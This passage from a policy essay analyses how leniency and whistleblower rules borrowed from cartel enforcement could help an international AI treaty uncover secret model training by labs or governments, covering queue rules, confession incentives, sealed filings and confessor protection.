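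Cancelling private claims is harder to justify, because the people harmed by a breach would lose their compensation. A 2004 American antitrust statute offers a compromise. A leniency recipient that cooperates with the people suing it can avoid triple damages and liability for the harm done by other cartel members. The protection is uncertain in practice. Williams (2022), in *US DOJ gives important new guidance for antitrust leniency*, reported that only one court had so far limited damages this way, and that the court gave no explanation.

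Jaspers, a European Commission official quoted in a commentary on JD Supra, warned that removing civil liability altogether could also "chill the interest" of later applicants, whose evidence the Commission often needs. An AI treaty could adopt the American compromise and the EU rule that keeps leniency statements out of damages cases. The EU rule doesn't protect documents that existed before the confession, such as emails, so even a fully binding marker would leave a developer open to lawsuits.

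### One breach and three confessions

Suppose Lab A and Lab B, two developers in different countries, secretly train a model together at two undeclared sites. Three confessions follow, all timed in Coordinated Universal Time:

- **Day 1:** An engineer at Lab A reports one site to the international body.
- **Day 2, 09:00:** Lab B reports the whole breach to its own regulator.
- **Day 2, 15:00:** Lab A reports the whole breach to the international body.

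If individuals have their own line, the engineer doesn't compete with either company. The companies' places depend on the ranking rule.

| Ranking rule | First company at the international body | First company at Lab B's regulator | First company in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate queues | Lab A | Lab B | Nobody yet |
| International-first: the body's queue decides rank everywhere | Lab A | Lab A | Lab A |
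| Earliest-anywhere: the earliest filing with any authority counts everywhere | Lab B | Lab B | Lab B |

With separate queues, each lab has immunity from one authority and remains exposed to the others. Lab A isn't even protected in its own country, where Lab B could still file first. Both would have to keep filing until they had covered every country that could punish them.

The international-first rule settles the matter at once, but Lab B loses to a company that confessed six hours later. That seems harsh if Lab B went to the regulator it knew best. But once labs understood the rule, they could avoid this by filing with the international body first.

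Earliest-anywhere appears fairer because it rewards whichever lab confessed first, but it requires every country to trust the time recorded by Lab B's regulator.

The separate line for individuals also lets a lab get immunity for the whole breach. In a combined queue, the engineer would be first for one site and a lab would be first for the other, so neither lab could get full immunity, even though both were ready to reveal the whole breach. The engineer's date should cover only the site the engineer reported, and relief should depend on the value of the evidence, as it does in anti-doping.

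Lab A should not inherit its engineer's date. Otherwise it would overtake Lab B because of a report it didn't make and might have tried to prevent. But if an employee's report had no effect on the company, the company would be under less pressure to confess. One compromise would keep full immunity available to companies for seven days after an individual first reports the breach. Lab A would qualify because it filed the next day, while a lab that waited a month could get only a reduction. A company wouldn't know whether the seven days had begun, so it would still have reason to hurry.

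### How a government could block the queue

Suppose the government of Lab B's country ordered the project and favours Lab B. Under the earliest-anywhere rule, it could have Lab B file a short confession with the national regulator as soon as the project started. The regulator would keep the filing secret and extend its deadline whenever necessary. If Lab A confessed a year later, the regulator would produce the old filing and Lab B would move into first place everywhere. A lab that expected this would have little reason to confess.

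Cartels could try something similar. The OECD's 2018 paper describes concerns that cartel members might take turns applying for leniency or use it to harm rivals. It also gives the counterargument that a cartel usually has many members, and it is hard to see how one member could control the others. A government that controls every lab in the project doesn't have that difficulty.

One remedy would be to require that a copy of each national filing be sent to the international body within four hours. A filing copied on time would keep its original date there, while one copied late would count only from the copy's arrival. The table applies this rule to Day 2, when Lab A files with the international body at 15:00.

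| What Lab B's regulator does | First company outside Lab B's country |
|---|---|
| Records the filing at 09:00 and sends a copy at 11:00 | Lab B |
| Records the filing at 09:00 and sends no copy | Lab A |
| Records the filing at 09:00 and sends a copy at 17:00 | Lab A |
| Learns of Lab A's confession at 15:30, creates a filing falsely timed at 14:00, and sends a copy at 16:00 | Lab B |

The duty works against a hidden filing. If the copy arrives on time, the international body has the confession and can investigate. If it doesn't, Lab B loses its place abroad. But the last row shows that a regulator can cheat by inventing a filing time inside the four-hour window. A shorter window would make this harder but wouldn't prevent it.

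It would be safer to rank labs by when the international body receives a readable copy, regardless of when the national regulator received the filing. Lab B could send its own copy at 09:00, so a slow or hostile regulator couldn't make it lose first place. The copy would need only what a marker requires, such as the sites, dates, participants and type of breach. This is effectively the international-first rule, except that labs may also file with their national regulator. It is also close to Taladay's clearing house, but a filing made only with a national authority wouldn't hold a place in the queue.

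A government could still give up a small secret to protect a larger one. *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders* (Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti, 2013) models firms that collude on several products. It finds that linking leniency across products can reduce detection and give firms a reason to create "sacrificial cartels" in minor products to protect more valuable ones. A government might similarly have Lab B confess to a small chip cluster in language broad enough to cover the main training run.

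The international body could limit this tactic in three ways. It could protect Lab B's place only for the sites and runs that Lab B names. It could require evidence about each of them within a fixed period that the national regulator can't extend. And it could move Lab A into first place if it found that Lab B had filed on the government's instructions. The EU's cartel programme would leave first place empty in that case, but doing so here would give the government what it wanted.

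### When confession pays

Suppose three authorities can fine a lab $400 million, $300 million and $300 million for a breach. Inspectors have a 30% chance of discovering the breach. If they discover it, or if another lab reports it, the lab pays all three fines. Assume the lab is first in the queue if it confesses, and that it cares only about its average cost. The table gives that cost in millions of dollars.

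| Situation | Silence | Confession |
|---|---|---|
| No rival will confess, and only the 400 fine is waived | 300 | 600 |
| No rival will confess, and all three fines are waived | 300 | 0 |
| A rival confesses with probability 0.5, and only the 400 fine is waived | 650 | 600 |
| A rival confesses with probability 0.5, and all three fines are waived | 650 | 0 |

Without a rival, a lab that stays silent pays 30% of 1,000 on average, or 300. Confessing would cost it 600 if confession cancels only the largest fine, so it stays silent. If there is a rival that confesses half the time, the silent lab pays 1,000 when the rival confesses and an average of 300 when it doesn't, for an overall average of 650. Confession is then cheaper, even with only one fine waived. This holds whenever the chance that the rival confesses exceeds about 43%.

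A date-carrying marker would put the lab first with the other two authorities but leave them free to refuse leniency. If each grants it with probability *q*, confession costs an average of 600 × (1 − *q*). With no rival, this is less than 300 only if *q* is above one half, so the lab would have to think each authority more likely than not to grant leniency.

Private claims can remove a lab's incentive to confess even if all three authorities waive their fines. If people could sue successfully whether the lab confessed or was caught, damages above about $430 million would make silence cheaper than confession for a lab with no rival. This is one reason to limit damages for a lab that cooperates.

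These figures leave out the profits that confession would end, which give the lab a further reason to stay silent.

A state that controls every lab can stop any rival from confessing. Silence then costs the lab 300 on average. A lab that confesses under a fully honoured marker pays no fine, but the state may retaliate by jailing managers, seizing the company or cancelling contracts. Confession is cheaper only if the retaliation costs the lab less than 300, or less than 100 if the chance of detection falls to 10%.

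Even this is optimistic, because a government might not fine a lab for following its orders. Suppose the home regulator is responsible for one of the two 300 fines and wouldn't collect it if foreign inspectors caught the lab. The expected cost of silence would then be 30% of 700, or 210. If the regulator also refused to honour the marker and imposed its 300 fine on a lab that confessed, confessing would be the worse choice even without any other retaliation.

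In these cases, the agreement would have to make detection more likely or retaliation less harmful, because a stronger marker isn't enough on its own. With no rival and all three fines enforceable, raising the chance of detection from 30% to 60% would double the amount of retaliation a lab could bear, from 300 to 600. Helping the confessors leave safely would reduce the harm to them personally, but it wouldn't protect a company's buildings or bank accounts.

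### Sharing leads and sharing confessions

A lab that confesses to one authority may also worry that the others will use its confession against it. Choi and Gerlach (2010), in *Global Cartels, Leniency Programs and International Antitrust Cooperation*, modelled this problem with two firms that can fix prices in two identical countries.

In each period, each authority has a small chance of receiving a lead that starts an investigation. The firms then decide where to confess. The first to confess in a country avoids its fine, and the other pays in full. If both confess together, each has an even chance of being first. If neither confesses, the investigation succeeds with a fixed probability. The model compares three policies:

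- **No sharing.** The firms may confess in one country and stay silent in the other. The prospect of future profits from both markets discourages either firm from breaking ranks in the second country. International firms can therefore confess less often than local ones, and sustain some cartels that local firms couldn't.
- **Sharing leads and investigation evidence, but not confessions.** A lead in one country starts investigations in both, and a successful investigation convicts the firms in both. This makes confession more common and cartels harder to sustain.
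- **Sharing everything.** A confession in one country also leads to conviction in the other, where the firms have no leniency. They no longer gain by confessing in only one country, so they choose between both and neither.

Sharing everything can therefore increase or reduce the number of confessions. The next table applies Choi and Gerlach's formulas to illustrative numbers. Each firm earns 50 per period in each country, each fine is 100, and both countries have open investigations. Each entry is a firm's average result for that period, assuming the cartel is otherwise stable.

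| What both firms do | Each investigation has a 40% chance of success | Each investigation has a 60% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent in both countries | −92 | −152 |
| Confess in one country, and the authority keeps the confession confidential | −60 | −90 |
| Confess in one country, and the authority shares the confession | −150 | −150 |
| Confess in both countries | −100 | −100 |

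Staying silent is costly because the authorities share their investigation evidence, so success in either investigation leads to fines in both countries. If each investigation has a 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

If confessions stay confidential, the firms do best by confessing in only one country, whether the success rate is 40% or 60%. If the authorities share confessions, that becomes their worst or nearly their worst option. Sharing therefore loses a confession at 40%, where the firms prefer to stay silent, and gains one at 60%, where they prefer to confess in both countries. In other cases, where fines are high enough relative to profits, sharing confessions prevents the cartel from forming at all.

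The model doesn't include a marker that works in both countries. Adding one would make a single confession count in both. That would remove the −150 outcome, but at a 40% success rate the firms would still prefer silence, which yields −92, to confessing, which yields −100. A shared marker can therefore fail to produce confessions if investigators are weak, even when every authority honours it.

This model should be applied to AI with some caution because it includes no employees who can report their company, no developer acting alone and no government protecting the breach. Its clearest lesson is to treat leads differently from confessions. An AI body could freely share chip sales records and the results of its own investigations while controlling access to what a confessor told it. The information rule in Scher and colleagues' draft would instead pass everything to the United States and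 China. Sharing everything might produce more confessions if inspections were very likely to succeed, but they would be less likely to succeed if a government hid the project in a military facility.

### Sealed filings for a state-directed breach

A sealed filing is a confession that the international body withholds from one or more governments. It could work as follows:

1. **Filing.** The confessor reports directly to the international body that a government ordered, funded or knowingly protected the breach. The report must contain at least one fact that investigators can check, such as the ministry that paid for the chips.
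2. **Automatic seal.** The body withholds the filing from every government for 14 days. No official may shorten this period.
3. **Review.** Three judges, chosen by lot from a standing panel, decide whether to extend the seal. Citizens of the accused state can't take part.
4. **Protection and investigation.** The confessor may leave the country while investigators look for independent evidence.
5. **Disclosure.** The judges lift the seal when secrecy is no longer necessary, and after 180 days at the latest. The confessor's original date then counts with every authority.

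The judges would ask only whether telling the accused government would create a real risk to people or evidence. Unlike the International Criminal Court when it applies its shielding test, they wouldn't have to decide whether the government was acting in bad faith, so they could rule in days and without publicly accusing anyone.

The seal should also keep a confession from the accused government's rivals. If the body hid an American engineer's confession from Washington but gave it to Beijing, the engineer would look like a spy and the United States would have good reason to leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues describe a useful precedent, the "third party rule", under which an intelligence agency can't pass on shared information without permission from the agency that supplied it. The body could give the confessor a similar right to refuse disclosure while the seal lasts.

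To reassure governments, the body could publish the number of sealed filings each year and let independent auditors examine them after the seals expired. This wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted its own analysts to see every report, but the body would receive few confessions about a government whose analysts could read them.

A regulator that fines a lab while the lab's confession is sealed should have to repay the fine after disclosure, provided the lab has perfected its marker. Repayment can't undo a prison sentence, so the judges should be able to lift part of the seal early if somebody faces arrest in a country the judges trust.

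Sealed filings also complicate the ordinary queue. If another lab asks whether first place is free, a truthful "no" could reveal that someone has confessed. The body could avoid this by putting sealed filings in a separate line and leaving the ordinary first place open. Two labs might then receive immunity for the same breach. That would be a large concession in an ordinary cartel case, but a reasonable one if the main purpose is to expose a government's secret project.

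### Getting past the veto

A seal would be useless if the accused government could overturn it with a veto like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft. The treaty would therefore have to give the judges their power directly and exclude their decisions from the veto.

Inspections need a different voting rule. The judges could order one unless every member of the Executive Council voted to stop it, so the accused government couldn't block it alone. The World Trade Organization uses this method, called reverse consensus, to adopt rulings in trade disputes. But the United States blocked appointments to the organisation's appeal body, which had too few members to hear new cases after December 2019. Judges on the AI panel should stay in office until their successors take over, so that a government can't recover its veto by blocking appointments.

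If the United States and China refused this rule, a weaker agreement could let them veto inspections but give them no vote on the seal, the confessor's relief or travel. The accused government could then keep inspectors out but couldn't use the Council to identify the confessor. Other governments could still watch the site by satellite, and Scher and colleagues would forbid states to interfere with that monitoring.

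A request for an inspection would alert the accused government, so the judges should wait until the confessor has had a chance to leave, unless delay would create an immediate danger.

### A lab acting under orders

A lab that confesses needs to know whether to stop the breach. Cartel authorities sometimes give conflicting instructions, according to the OECD's 2018 paper. Some require applicants to stop before they apply, while others want them to continue until the authorities are ready to search. Stopping a training run could alert the government, but continuing could produce the dangerous model the agreement was meant to prevent.

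The judges could allow the lab to continue for a few days under written instructions if technical experts thought the run was far from a dangerous level. The lab would have to preserve its records and start nothing new. If the run was close to that level, it should stop at once, even if inspectors then lose the chance to surprise the lab. A confessor should know this before filing, since an immediate stop may force them to leave home with a few hours' notice.

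A lab that committed a breach under government orders should be eligible for immunity but not guaranteed it. The lab would have to disclose the orders before inspectors found the breach, and if it had coerced others, it could get only a reduced penalty.

Foreign authorities could waive their own penalties for the lab but couldn't protect it from its home government, so a foreign subsidiary or supplier may be more likely to confess than the lab's head office.

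### Leaving the country

Before it accepts its first sealed filing, the AI body should have a list of countries that have agreed to receive confessors. Each case should have one responsible country, which should provide emergency travel papers within 72 hours and decide on permanent residence within six months, to avoid a wait like the Stepanovs'.

The engineer's family should receive papers at the same time, because the government could otherwise threaten those who stayed behind. Where possible, the host should not be the accused state's main rival. An American engineer who moved to Switzerland would be harder to portray as a Chinese agent than one who moved to Beijing.

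Leaving can expose the confessor. If only 20 people know about a project and one disappears with their family, the government can identify that person without seeing the filing. Some people will be safer staying in their jobs while investigators find evidence elsewhere. They should be able to refuse evacuation and withdraw their statement before the body uses it. The body would still know what they had said, but it could search for other proof without relying on the statement.

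### False accusations

Secrecy would also protect people who lie. A lab might falsely accuse a competitor, or an intelligence service might send someone with a false confession to learn how the body handles sealed filings. Sealed filings would have their own line, so a false one couldn't take first place from a genuine applicant in the ordinary queue, but it could still waste inspectors' time. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, so a government could try to use them up with false reports before starting a secret project.

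The judges should therefore require some independent evidence, such as missing chips or unexplained power use, before they order an inspection. A sealed statement alone should never prove that a government broke the agreement. The accused government should be able to answer the evidence before any penalty. If it couldn't answer fairly without knowing the source, the body would have to do without that evidence, as the World Bank sometimes must.

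Someone who knowingly lies should lose any relief and face prosecution in the host country. An honest mistake should carry no penalty, because an engineer inside a secret project may know about one room full of chips and be wrong about what the chips are doing. If investigators find nothing within 180 days, the body should close the case without publishing the accusation. The engineer should keep any protection already granted, since the government may still find out who made the report.
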